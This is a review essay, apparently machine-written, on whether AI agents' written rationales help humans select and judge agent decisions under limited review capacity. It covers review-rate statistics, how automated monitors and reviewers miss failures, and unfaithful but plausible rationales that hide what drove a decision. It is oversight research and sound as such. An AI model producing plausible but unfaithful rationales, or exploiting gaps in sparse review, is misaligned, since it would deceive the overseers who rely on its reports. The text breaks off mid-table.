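# Whether explanations of AI agents' decisions make selective human review feasible

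## Selective review and what a rationale is meant to add

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, which an operator has connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. Because definitions differ between fields, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) did not settle on one when they surveyed 30 widely used products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They instead required four properties: autonomy (the agent makes consequential decisions without continuous user input), goal complexity (it breaks a broad objective into parts), environmental interaction (it changes things in the world, whereas a plain chatbot only converses) and generality (it can handle new and loosely specified tasks).

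An AI agent that handles refund claims for an online shop might settle thousands of them a day. Staff can't read that many decisions, so they check some and let the rest take effect unchecked. This is called selective review. The agent can also attach a rationale to each decision, which is a sentence or two on why it decided as it did. Rationales are meant to help staff choose which decisions to check and then judge whether those decisions are right.

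### Why people check only some decisions

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the general argument that human review cannot keep up with agents. An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate text faster than anyone can meaningfully read them. Users also have to judge the safety of each step while pursuing their own task, and after enough requests for permission they stop looking closely at what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Over longer periods they lose practice at the underlying work. Mitchell and colleagues take this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. Their position paper relies on older automation research and on developers' accounts of their own work.

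*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go in). Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues warn that many defects do not lead to a reversal.

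The pattern in public code is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI repositories from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Humans typically reviewed pull requests with traces of AI authorship less often than others. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a group with strong signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

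People review the smallest share of agent activity inside the companies that build the most capable agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people see about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

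### Selection and adjudication

Selective review consists of two separate jobs. Selection is the step that decides which decisions a person will check. Adjudication is the step in which the person decides whether a selected decision is right. An error has to get through both before anyone corrects it, so the yield of the whole arrangement is a product:

errors caught = number of errors × share of errors selected × chance that the reviewer detects a selected error

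Suppose the refund agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong, and staff have time to review 1,000. If selection captures 60% of the errors, reviewers see 120 wrong decisions. If they detect half of those, they catch 60 and miss 140, including 80 they never opened and 60 they approved. A random selection of 1,000 decisions would include only 20 wrong ones on average, and the same reviewers would catch about 10. Even flawless reviewers would catch only those 20, so when staff can review only a small share of decisions, more accurate review cannot make up for poor selection.

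A real case comes close to that limit. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an agent that investigated 60 possible frauds and got 21 of them wrong. An escalation rule sent a case to a person if the agent asked for help or if it contradicted a statistical classifier that had given the case a clearly high or low score. The rule escalated only two cases. The agent had got both wrong, so no reviewer's time was wasted, but the other 19 errors never reached a reviewer. The researchers had also written the rule after seeing the agent's failures on those same cases, which should have made it perform better on them than it would on new ones.

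Several papers study how to choose what people review. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compares ways of ranking cases when people can review 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them. Some rankings consider how much a human reader is likely to add, and others consider how much harm a wrong decision would do. The proposed score combines the two because a model can be very uncertain about a case without a human opinion improving the outcome. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) applies the review budget within a single case. An AI system assesses a manuscript on factors such as novelty and soundness, and a person re-examines only some of those factors. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes selection by stakes, with people reviewing only items that are contested, cross a boundary of authority or carry consequential risk. Operators can also route cases by the model's confidence,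 or set a rule for when an agent must interrupt a person.

A written rationale would be one more signal for selecting which decisions to review. To use it, a person or program would have to read the rationales even for decisions that nobody goes on to review. At fifteen seconds each, reading 10,000 rationales takes almost 42 hours. The rationales for wrong decisions would also have to look different from the rest, because if all rationales are equally fluent, sorting by them is no better than choosing decisions at random.

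In adjudication, the reviewer has already opened the decision, so a reason helps if it leads quickly to something that settles the question. A reason can help a reviewer choose which decisions to open without helping to adjudicate them, or the reverse. "No receipt found, purchase assumed" is an excellent cue to open a decision, but it doesn't help the reviewer determine whether the customer bought the item. "Receipt dated 3 May, claim dated 20 May" lets a reviewer settle the timing in moments, but it doesn't stand out in a list of thousands. A study of one use therefore provides little evidence about the other. An experiment that shows participants every decision and asks for a verdict on each measures only adjudication.

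The formula also leaves out the good decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. In the invented example, 880 of the 1,000 selected decisions are right. If reviewers overturn a tenth of those, they spoil 88 good decisions while catching 60 bad ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how observers tell a signal from noise, separates sensitivity (how well a reviewer tells wrong decisions from right ones) from the criterion (how much doubt the reviewer needs before rejecting a decision). A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious catches more errors without getting better at recognising them.

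Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a shift of this kind in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had five language models audit restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, varying how elaborately the accompanying text claimed to have checked each requirement and whether each customer review was labelled with the restaurant it described. The models detected more than 99% of planted errors throughout. But the most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations when there was no such text, rising to 96% as the claims grew more detailed. Labelling the customer reviews sharply reduced these wrongful rejections but did not eliminate them. The overseers were language models, and the customer review that exposed each error was always on display, so these rates do not apply to a tired person reading a long log. The distinction is still relevant to human review. *Keeping an Eye on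 AI* (2026) also treats human monitoring as signal detection, and names as a precondition that the person can notice the relevant cues, which a poor interface or too little time may prevent.

There is little evidence on how well human reviewers catch the failures that automated monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues report that outside testers have planted failures in agent transcripts to see what the monitors miss, but they know of no published test of the reviewers. They propose planting flaws across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. The US airport screening agency tests its officers in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto live X-ray feeds.

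### Rationales, evidence and adequacy

Papers use the words "explanation", "reasoning" and "trace" differently. The table defines the main terms as used here, with examples from the imaginary refund agent, whose shop accepts claims for damaged goods within 30 days.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | A statement in words of why a system made a decision, for the person who judges that decision | "Approved: the parcel arrived damaged and the claim came within 30 days." |
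| Trace | The step-by-step record of what the agent did, with its intermediate text, tool calls or screenshots | A log in which the agent opens the order, reads the customer's email and issues the payment |
| Evidence | Source material that a reviewer can inspect directly, as distinct from the system's argument about it | The customer's photograph of the parcel |
| Overreliance | Accepting a system's output when it is wrong | A reviewer confirms a refund on a claim that came after 45 days |
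| Underreliance | Rejecting or ignoring a system's output when it is right | A reviewer blocks a refund that the shop owes |
| Faithful rationale | One that states what actually produced the decision, whether or not it sounds convincing | "Approved: the customer has a gold account," when the account did tip the decision |
| Merely plausible rationale | One that sounds convincing but does not state what produced the decision | "Approved: the parcel arrived damaged," when the gold account tipped the decision |

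The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations follows *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which warns that an explanation with legal consequences may do the most harm when it is plausible but unfaithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes language models' tendency toward such explanations to how developers train them, and adds that most evaluations of the models' self-explanations also reward plausibility. There is no agreed test for faithfulness. Since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers rely on proxies, which can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

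An unfaithful rationale can still be useful for adjudication. If the agent approved a refund because of the customer's gold account but wrote that the parcel was damaged, a reviewer can look at the photograph, see the damage and correctly let the refund stand. The harm comes at selection, because the true reason would have identified a whole class of decisions that deserved review. The photograph is the reviewer's evidence in this example, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises against counting an explanation as evidence unless it makes a check possible.

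Under the working definition, a rationale is adequate if it lets a reviewer separate right from wrong decisions better than they could without it, or equally well at a lower verification cost, meaning the time and effort needed to find out whether a decision is right. The standard compares what reviewers do with and without the rationale. Readers' satisfaction with a rationale does not make it adequate, and neither does a high rate of agreement with the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything an accurate system proposes will score well while merely complying.

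Reviewers can also err by relying on an AI too little. In the question-answering contests of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from the AI's help, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of cases where they had started out correct. The features of an explanation that predicted a correct answer also differed from the features that people trusted. Readers may therefore overlook useful evidence in a rationale about whether the answer is correct.

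### Two expectations about reasons

One expected benefit of reasons is that errors take less effort to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh effort against benefit when they choose whether to accept an AI recommendation, do the task alone, or verify the recommendation, perhaps with the help of its explanation. On this account, explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier studies because reading them saved no effort. Overreliance should fall when checking the explanation takes much less work than doing the task. Easier checking would help selective review because reviewers might detect more of the errors in the decisions they open and would also have time to open more decisions.

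The rival expectation is that reasons make any decision easier to accept. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used three datasets to test people working with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

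Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the two effects more finely. Their 308 participants answered hard factual questions with the help of prepared AI responses, half of them wrong. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean the supporting details given with an answer, whether or not these reflect how the model reached it. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Average accuracy across the two kinds of question rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, but participants resisted fewer of the wrong answers, which is a loss for someone whose job is to catch errors.

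Giving participants links to sources without any explanation worked better. Their agreement with wrong answers dropped to 68.2%, and their agreement with correct ones rose to 73.4%. They also took longer, averaging 1.39 minutes on wrong answers with sources and 0.89 without, even though 189 of the 308 never clicked a link. Most people in a pilot study had got the questions wrong, which helps explain why the wrong answers were so persuasive.

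Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and richer logs will solve the problem of oversight. But they argue that an explanation only helps a reader who has attention to spare, and that prolonged work with agents uses up that attention. Short experiments, such as the study by Kim and colleagues, in which the median participant finished in 15.3 minutes, cannot settle that second point.

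## A game-playing agent that gives reasons: what people call adequate

People often call a rationale adequate because of how it reads, before anyone has tested whether it helps them find errors. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) shows in detail what they respond to. The study uses the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then hops between floating logs across a river to reach a landing spot at the top of the screen. The researchers built a system that gives a reason in English for each of the frog's moves, and asked people to rate the reasons, partly on whether they adequately justified the moves.

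The system imitates human explanations. *Rationalization* (2017), an earlier paper from the same group, defined the task as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. The argument is that people communicate well by giving plausible motives for what they did, even when those motives don't match what went on in their brains. Non-experts can follow such explanations, and a computer can produce them fast enough to keep up with a game. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that this approach gives up an accurate view of how the agent decides, and that some users may need more technical explanations as well.

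### From players' remarks to generated reasons

The researchers first needed examples of people explaining their moves. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) describes an earlier phase in which 12 players supplied 225 explained moves and the team wrote a grammar to produce more sentences like theirs. For the 2019 study, the team used only players' own words. Sixty people recruited online played a modified version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after every move. During the pause, a microphone switched on, the player said why they had made the move, and speech-recognition software transcribed the explanation for the player to correct. After the game, players went back through all their moves and could edit any explanation. This produced more than 2,000 moves, each paired with a spoken reason.

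The team then trained an encoder-decoder network, a design common in machine translation at the time. The encoder read a string of symbols for the objects on the game's grid, followed by the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives. The decoder then wrote a sentence, word by word. Training made these sentences more like those players had spoken in similar situations.

The network therefore estimates what a player would have said after making this move in this position. Its input doesn't include the calculation that led the agent to the move, so two agents that chose the same move for different reasons would get the same rationale. The rationale is faithful only if it happens to match what the agent computed.

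The researchers produced two styles of rationale by changing the generator's input. The "focused-view" generator received only a seven-by-seven window of the grid around the frog. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error what moves earn rewards, could play well with the same window. The "complete-view" generator received the whole board. During its training, the researchers replaced each grid element with a dummy value 20% of the time to keep the network from learning coincidental patterns. The two styles therefore differ in how their generators were trained as well as in field of view.

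For one backward move, the focused-view rationale was "I had to move back so that I do not fall off." The complete-view rationale was that the frog jumped "because the middle log was not going to come in time", followed by a plan for the next jumps that required "the laws" to line up. Players had presumably said "logs", and nobody had cleaned the transcripts by hand.

### What people rated, and what they liked

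In the first of two user studies, 128 participants watched five short videos, each showing one move with three rationales side by side. The network had generated one of them, in the focused-view style for half the participants and the complete-view style for the rest. Another was a random explanation from the players' collection. The remaining one was an "exemplary" explanation, which three researchers had unanimously picked from the collection as the best for that move. Participants used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with four statements about each rationale:

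- Confidence: it makes me confident in the character's ability to perform its task.
- Human-likeness: it looks as if a human made it.
- Adequate justification: it adequately justifies the action.
- Understandability: it helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Both generated styles scored significantly better than the random explanations on all four measures, and the exemplary human explanations scored better still. Complete-view rationales received higher ratings than focused-view ones. Both groups saw the same exemplary explanations, but participants who saw the complete-view style rated them lower, probably because they were judging the three rationales against each other. A reviewer who sees one rationale per decision can't make that comparison, so we can't infer from these scores how the same rationale would be rated alone.

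The comparison with random explanations shows that the generated sentences suited the scene. It provides little evidence about oversight, partly because the moves in the videos came from human players. The researchers fed those moves into the network and presented the output as the agent's reasons, so the rationales didn't explain decisions made by an agent. Participants also didn't have to judge whether a move was good, and no group watched the moves without rationales, so the study can't show whether the rationales were adequate in the sense defined earlier.

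Participants had to explain their ratings in writing, and the researchers sorted these comments into five features.

| Feature | What it means | Ratings it influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | The rationale correctly describes the relevant events on the screen | Confidence, adequate justification, understandability |
| Intelligibility | It is coherent and mostly free of language errors | Confidence, human-likeness |
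| Awareness | It shows a grasp of the surroundings and the rules of the game | Confidence, adequate justification |
| Relatability | It justifies the move in a way and a style that the reader identifies with | Human-likeness, understandability |
| Strategic detail | It shows planning and foresight | Confidence, human-likeness |

Participants judged whether a rationale adequately justified a move by how accurately it described the situation and how aware of the situation the agent seemed. They marked down rationales with irrelevant details, and one reported very low confidence in those that mentioned an object that wasn't there. This check is sensible, and participants could make it because they could see the game, but it only tests whether the rationale fits the scene. The frog could correctly report a clear path ahead and still hop into a space that a truck is about to reach.

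Some participants asked themselves whether they would have given the same reasons for the move, and found a rationale easier to understand if they would. This relatability is a riskier guide, because a reviewer who relies on it is likely to miss an error they would have made too.

Two of the features had mixed effects. Some people took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others thought only a human could write without errors. Some associated planning ahead with human thought and others with a rigid algorithm. Ehsan and colleagues inferred all five features from comments and did not vary them one at a time, so the study can't show how much each one raises a rating.

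In the second study, 65 new participants compared the two generated styles side by side. They chose which gave them more confidence in the agent, and which they would want from a companion robot that had made a mistake and from one that had done something unexpected but not wrong. They preferred the complete-view style by 48 to 15 for confidence, 46 to 17 for mistakes and 45 to 18 for unexpected behaviour. Many participants correctly sensed that this style drew on more of the board, although nobody had told them how the system worked.

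Many who preferred the longer reasons thought these would make faults easier to find. One wrote that knowing the agent's plan "would allow me to catch mistakes earlier before it makes them". A minority preferred the short style because it would let them look for the fault one step at a time. The study didn't test either belief, since the robot that made a mistake was hypothetical.

There is also a reason to doubt the majority's preference. Ehsan and Riedl explain that the focused-view generator works from what the agent considers, but they expected the complete-view generator to use information that the algorithm ignores. Someone using the more popular complete-view explanations to repair the agent could spend time on a log that had no influence on its decision.

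### Reasons, plain announcements and bare numbers

Both of those studies compared one reason with another. A follow-up, *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021), also included agents that gave no reason. Participants imagined being space explorers trapped on another planet, where they depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched three robots succeed and fail at this task. One robot gave reasons generated by a network similar to the Frogger one. Another only announced its moves, such as "I will move right". The third displayed its Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of how much future reward each move will bring. The numbers had no labels, and nobody told participants what they were.

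All three robots used the same algorithm and made identical moves, so a participant who had more confidence in one of them was responding to how it communicated.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 university students taking an AI course with people recruited online who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The second group has 53 people in the preprint and 83 in the published version, although the main result tables are the same. Participants ranked the robots on understandability, confidence, intelligence and friendliness, and on how willing they were to give each robot a second chance after it failed.

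Across both groups, the robot that gave reasons ranked highest. Its odds of a higher rank were about 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its moves, which had about 2.7 times the odds of the robot that showed numbers. The AI students preferred the reasons to both alternatives on all five measures (friendliness, intelligence, confidence, understandability and a second chance). People without an AI background significantly preferred reasons to plain announcements only on friendliness, and on intelligence they showed no preference among the three robots.

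The friendliness result partly reflects qualities unrelated to justification. Participants found one of the robot's remarks, "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!", funny and engaging, and some said they were rooting for the robot. An operator who used such ratings to choose between rationales might pick the funnier one even if it justified the decision less well.

The two groups also found uses for the other robots' output that the designers had not intended. The AI students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, though they found it harder to understand. Many assumed that numbers implied a sound method and that they could use them to debug the robot if it failed. A few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest value. But Q-values show only how the agent ranks its options, not why, and nothing indicated which number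 belonged to which move. Some people without an AI background trusted the numbers because they could not understand them, and one judged the robot to be intelligent for that reason.

This second group also found the plain announcements reassuring, because a robot that said it would go right and then went right seemed to be working properly. Such a match does show that an agent did what it said, but not that the action was correct. A refund agent that reports paying £40 and does pay £40 would pass this check even if the shop owed the customer nothing. The AI students were less impressed, and some pointed out that a few lines of code could produce such announcements.

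In the published version, Ehsan and colleagues call these effects an explainability pitfall, meaning harm that comes from adding an explanation without anyone intending to mislead. They suggest interrupting snap judgments with prompts or delays, and training people on examples in which the numbers are wrong, but they tested neither remedy. The study also can't establish that AI knowledge caused the differences between the groups, because the researchers could not randomly assign people an AI background, and students at one university differ from online workers in other ways.

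Another experiment gives some reason not to tailor explanations too closely to their readers. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, had 149 people use a system that flagged inappropriate comments and explained its decisions. Of the personal characteristics they examined, only age and the trait of openness affected how well people actually understood the system. The two findings are compatible because people can prefer different explanations but still learn the same things from them.

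### Asking people and testing them

Ratings would still be useful to an operator if they predicted how well people judge decisions, but the Frogger and space-robot studies didn't test this because they collected only opinions. Many researchers still do the same. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns software agents built around beliefs, desires and intentions, uses a questionnaire that asks people whether an explanation is satisfying, sufficiently detailed and complete. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that 75% of 12 participants answered "yes" when asked whether each of two explanations made sense.

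A rationale may not improve people's opinion of an agent. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI assistant built into an online platform. Of the participants who received a brief rationale, 75.4% reported seeing it, but it had a near-zero effect on how intelligent they thought the assistant was. The experiment did not measure whether they found the rationale useful.

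Riedl, who worked on the Frogger study, also worked on a later one that tested what people could do with an explanation. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people four videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a game world. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not get the answer from common sense. In each video the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to identify the change by picking one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a one-in-sixteen chance of being correct.

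Everyone saw the video and four snapshots from it. The explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to act correctly. A network produced these pictures after learning, from the agent's own experience in reverse order, to work back from a later state to an earlier one. The pictures significantly improved people's understanding of the agent's behaviour. They also raised satisfaction and trust, and lowered reported mental effort.

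This is much closer to adjudication than a rating scale is, and the comparison group shows what people could work out without the explanation. But participants already knew that the agent had failed. A reviewer has to discover the failure first, and an explanation that helps people locate the fault once they know the agent has failed may not help them notice the failure.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could predict what an agent would do next. Their system fits a decision tree, a branching set of simple rules, to the agent's observed behaviour. It then gives the rules that apply to the current situation to a language model, which turns them into a sentence. This ties the explanation to what the agent does, although the tree only approximates how the agent decides. Participants predicted the agent's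 next action more accurately with these explanations, and found them as helpful for this as a human expert's. However, they had trouble recognising invented facts in an explanation.

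## Whether ratings predict decisions: three experiments

A reviewer has to decide whether an agent was right. Researchers use ratings of explanations and predictions of the agent's next action as proxies for that decision because they are easier to collect and score. A rating takes a few seconds, and researchers can check a prediction against what the agent did next, whereas a test of real decisions needs cases for which somebody has established the truth. The proxies are useful only if explanations that do well on them also lead people to better decisions.

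Ratings are people's own reports of their trust, satisfaction, confidence or care. Behavioural measures record what people do, such as the errors they catch, the decisions they change and the time they spend. There are good reasons to expect the two to differ. Trust is a broad impression of a system, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* explains, while reliance is a choice people make case by case, and someone may have to rely on a system they don't much trust. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes trust in automation as a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and each of these can diverge from the others.

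The two kinds of measure are still related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variance in how far people followed the advice. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report lower reliance, and those who used the explanations more tended to report higher reliance, though both relationships were fairly weak. One participant commented, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An operator who chooses the interface with the highest trust scores could therefore end up with the one whose users check least.

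### Predicting the AI's answer and judging the meal

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both stand-ins using photographs of food. A proxy task is an artificial exercise that researchers use in place of the decision a system is meant to support. Here the decision was whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and the proxy task was to predict the AI's answer.

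The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on 6 of the 24 plates. Each participant saw one kind of explanation for 12 plates and another kind for the other 12. Example explanations (which Buçinca and colleagues call inductive) showed four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar, leaving people to draw their own conclusion. Ingredient explanations (which they call deductive) listed the main foods that the AI had recognised. Either kind could expose a mistake. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a participant could discover the error by comparing the plate with the four examples.

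In the first experiment, 183 people did the proxy task. They saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw the AI's recommendation alone, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

| Measure | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal with explanations |
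|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | Examples 3.55, ingredients 3.40 | Examples 3.44, ingredients 3.68 |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI erred | Examples 40%, ingredients 41% | Examples 63%, ingredients 48% |

The proxy task was a poor guide to which explanation people would trust and prefer, because both results reversed when people made the real decision. It also didn't reveal that the explanations would differ in how well they exposed errors. Zhang and colleagues' test of whether people could predict an agent's next action is also a proxy task, so its encouraging result doesn't show whether the same explanations would help people catch the agent's mistakes.

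The ratings were misleading even when people gave them after making real decisions. Participants trusted the AI more when it explained its recommendations with ingredients, and 68% found it more helpful that way than with examples. But participants followed 52% of its wrong recommendations with ingredients and 37% with examples. Examples do not seem to have simply made them more suspicious, because they rejected 22% of correct recommendations with examples and 19% with ingredients, which was not a significant difference.

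The problem did not show up in overall accuracy. The AI was right three times out of four, so the weighted average of the figures for correct and incorrect recommendations is about 74% for examples and 73% for ingredients. An operator comparing only those totals would conclude that the choice of explanation made no difference. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%, so people were not adding much to the AI either.

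Ratings were a better guide to whether to show explanations at all. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), found it more helpful, and answered more accurately (74% against 68%). An operator who relied on ratings would have been right to add explanations but would have chosen the worse of the two kinds.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. The proxy task forces people to study the explanation, and those who did it found the ingredient lists more demanding and preferred the examples. Someone judging a meal can just glance at the explanation. The researchers also asked 11 participants to think aloud while judging meals. One said that if the AI recognised a steak, it probably knew more about steak fat than they did. People judged the Frogger rationales in a similar way, gaining confidence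 in the move when the rationale described the scene accurately.

Eight of those 11 preferred the examples, as did participants in the proxy task but not those who judged meals silently. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. If so, reviewers who think aloud while an operator watches will work more carefully than they usually do. But the group was small and consisted mostly of graduate students.

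The two main experiments differed in what participants knew as well as in how much attention they demanded. People doing the proxy task knew the true fat content, so unlike people judging the meal, they could tell when the AI would have to answer yes to be correct. The differences in trust were also small, at 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale. Still, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Stated preferences, including those of content moderators who compare explanations, therefore need checking against the decisions people make.

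### Reasons with nothing in them

If people respond to the presence of a reason more than to its content, an empty reason should score as well as a useful one. Psychologists call an empty reason "placebic", a term from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). In that study, the researchers approached 120 people about to use a photocopier in a university library and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a placebic one ("because I have to make copies"), which added no information because everyone uses a photocopier to make copies.

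When the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, 60% agreed to the bare request, 93% to the request with the placebic reason and 94% to the one with the real reason. When the person asking had more pages, 24% agreed with or without the placebic reason, and 42% agreed when given the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script and agree to a small favour if given any reason, but start to consider the reason's content when agreeing would inconvenience them.

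The evidence for this result is thin, though it offers an appealing explanation of why rationales persuade, since a reviewer who can approve a refund with one click is in a similar position to someone granting a small favour. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that the striking comparison involves only 15 people in each group. The difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14, and the design allowed many other comparisons. Across all participants, the placebic reason raised agreement by 12.5 points with a standard error of 11, which is compatible with no effect.

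A partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result. It found that people at photocopiers did pay attention to the reason, agreeing less often when it was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Langer and colleagues replied, as Gelman recounts, that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That is much weaker than the popular claim that the word "because" works by itself.

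Experiments with AI systems have also produced mixed results. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty, or "placebic", explanations in a prototype that recommended food. The 30 participants were split between no explanation, a placebic one and a real one, and those given placebic and real explanations showed similar levels of trust. But *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to a human. Both findings may be right, since people can find something to object to in a strange explanation but not in an empty one that sounds sensible.

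In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger test that measured both satisfaction and understanding. It used Social Security, the US public pension, which pays more each month to people who start claiming later. Participants saw the lifespans and benefit amounts of invented people, some of them married, and chose the claiming age that would give each person the most money in total. An online calculator supplied the correct answers.

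The researchers divided 189 people equally into three groups. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the correct ages after each one. One group received no explanation. Another received a placebic explanation, for instance that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The third received an explanation the researchers call "actionable" because it adds new information about how the answer depends on the facts, for instance that this person will live a long time and so should file later to increase their monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more scenarios without help, with a cash bonus for accuracy.

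| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those given placebic ones, by about half a year per choice. The evidence that actionable explanations are better than none is weaker. Although the actionable group earned significantly higher bonuses than the group given no explanation, its advantage in average error was not significant (p = 0.073). On both measures, the placebic group and the group given no explanation performed equally well, within a margin the researchers had set.

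The final survey did not detect the difference. When asked whether they enjoyed the AI agent and were satisfied with its explanations, the two groups gave similar average answers, and the researchers could rule out a gap of more than half a point on a seven-point scale. The paper bases its claim that people found empty and useful explanations equally satisfying on this result, which covers only one of the three survey measures. The groups did not differ significantly on the other two, which were how well the practice had prepared them and how much the explanations had helped them understand, but the data could not show that the groups were equivalent on these measures.

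The researchers had also predicted that people would be more satisfied with a placebic explanation than with none, but they found no significant difference in how the two groups rated the practice session.

Two survey measures did correlate with performance. People who said the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.39), and so did people who found the explanations helpful (−0.32). Shymanski and colleagues take this to mean that people feel satisfied when they do well, whatever explanation they had. The timing of the survey supports this interpretation, because participants filled it in after a test that had shown them their error and bonus for every choice. A reviewer who approves a wrong refund usually gets no such feedback, so reviewers' ratings may be even less informative than those of the participants.

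The task also differs from review. The system's answers were always correct, and participants used the explanations to learn a general rule, so they never had to decide whether an answer was right. The experiment therefore shows that satisfaction ratings may not reflect whether an explanation teaches anything, but it leaves open whether actionable explanations help people detect errors.

### Feeling careful and finding the defect

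In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote Python code, and their only job was to detect faults. Each person completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent wrote correct code for one task and faulty code for the other two. One of the faults was a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The other made the checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, so a pass did not mean the code was correct.

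The researchers did not vary what the agent said about its code, so the experiment is evidence about whether reviewers know how well they have reviewed something, not about the effect of a rationale. It separates three things that people might mean by oversight.

| Kind of oversight | Definition | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work | Their ratings of confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 |
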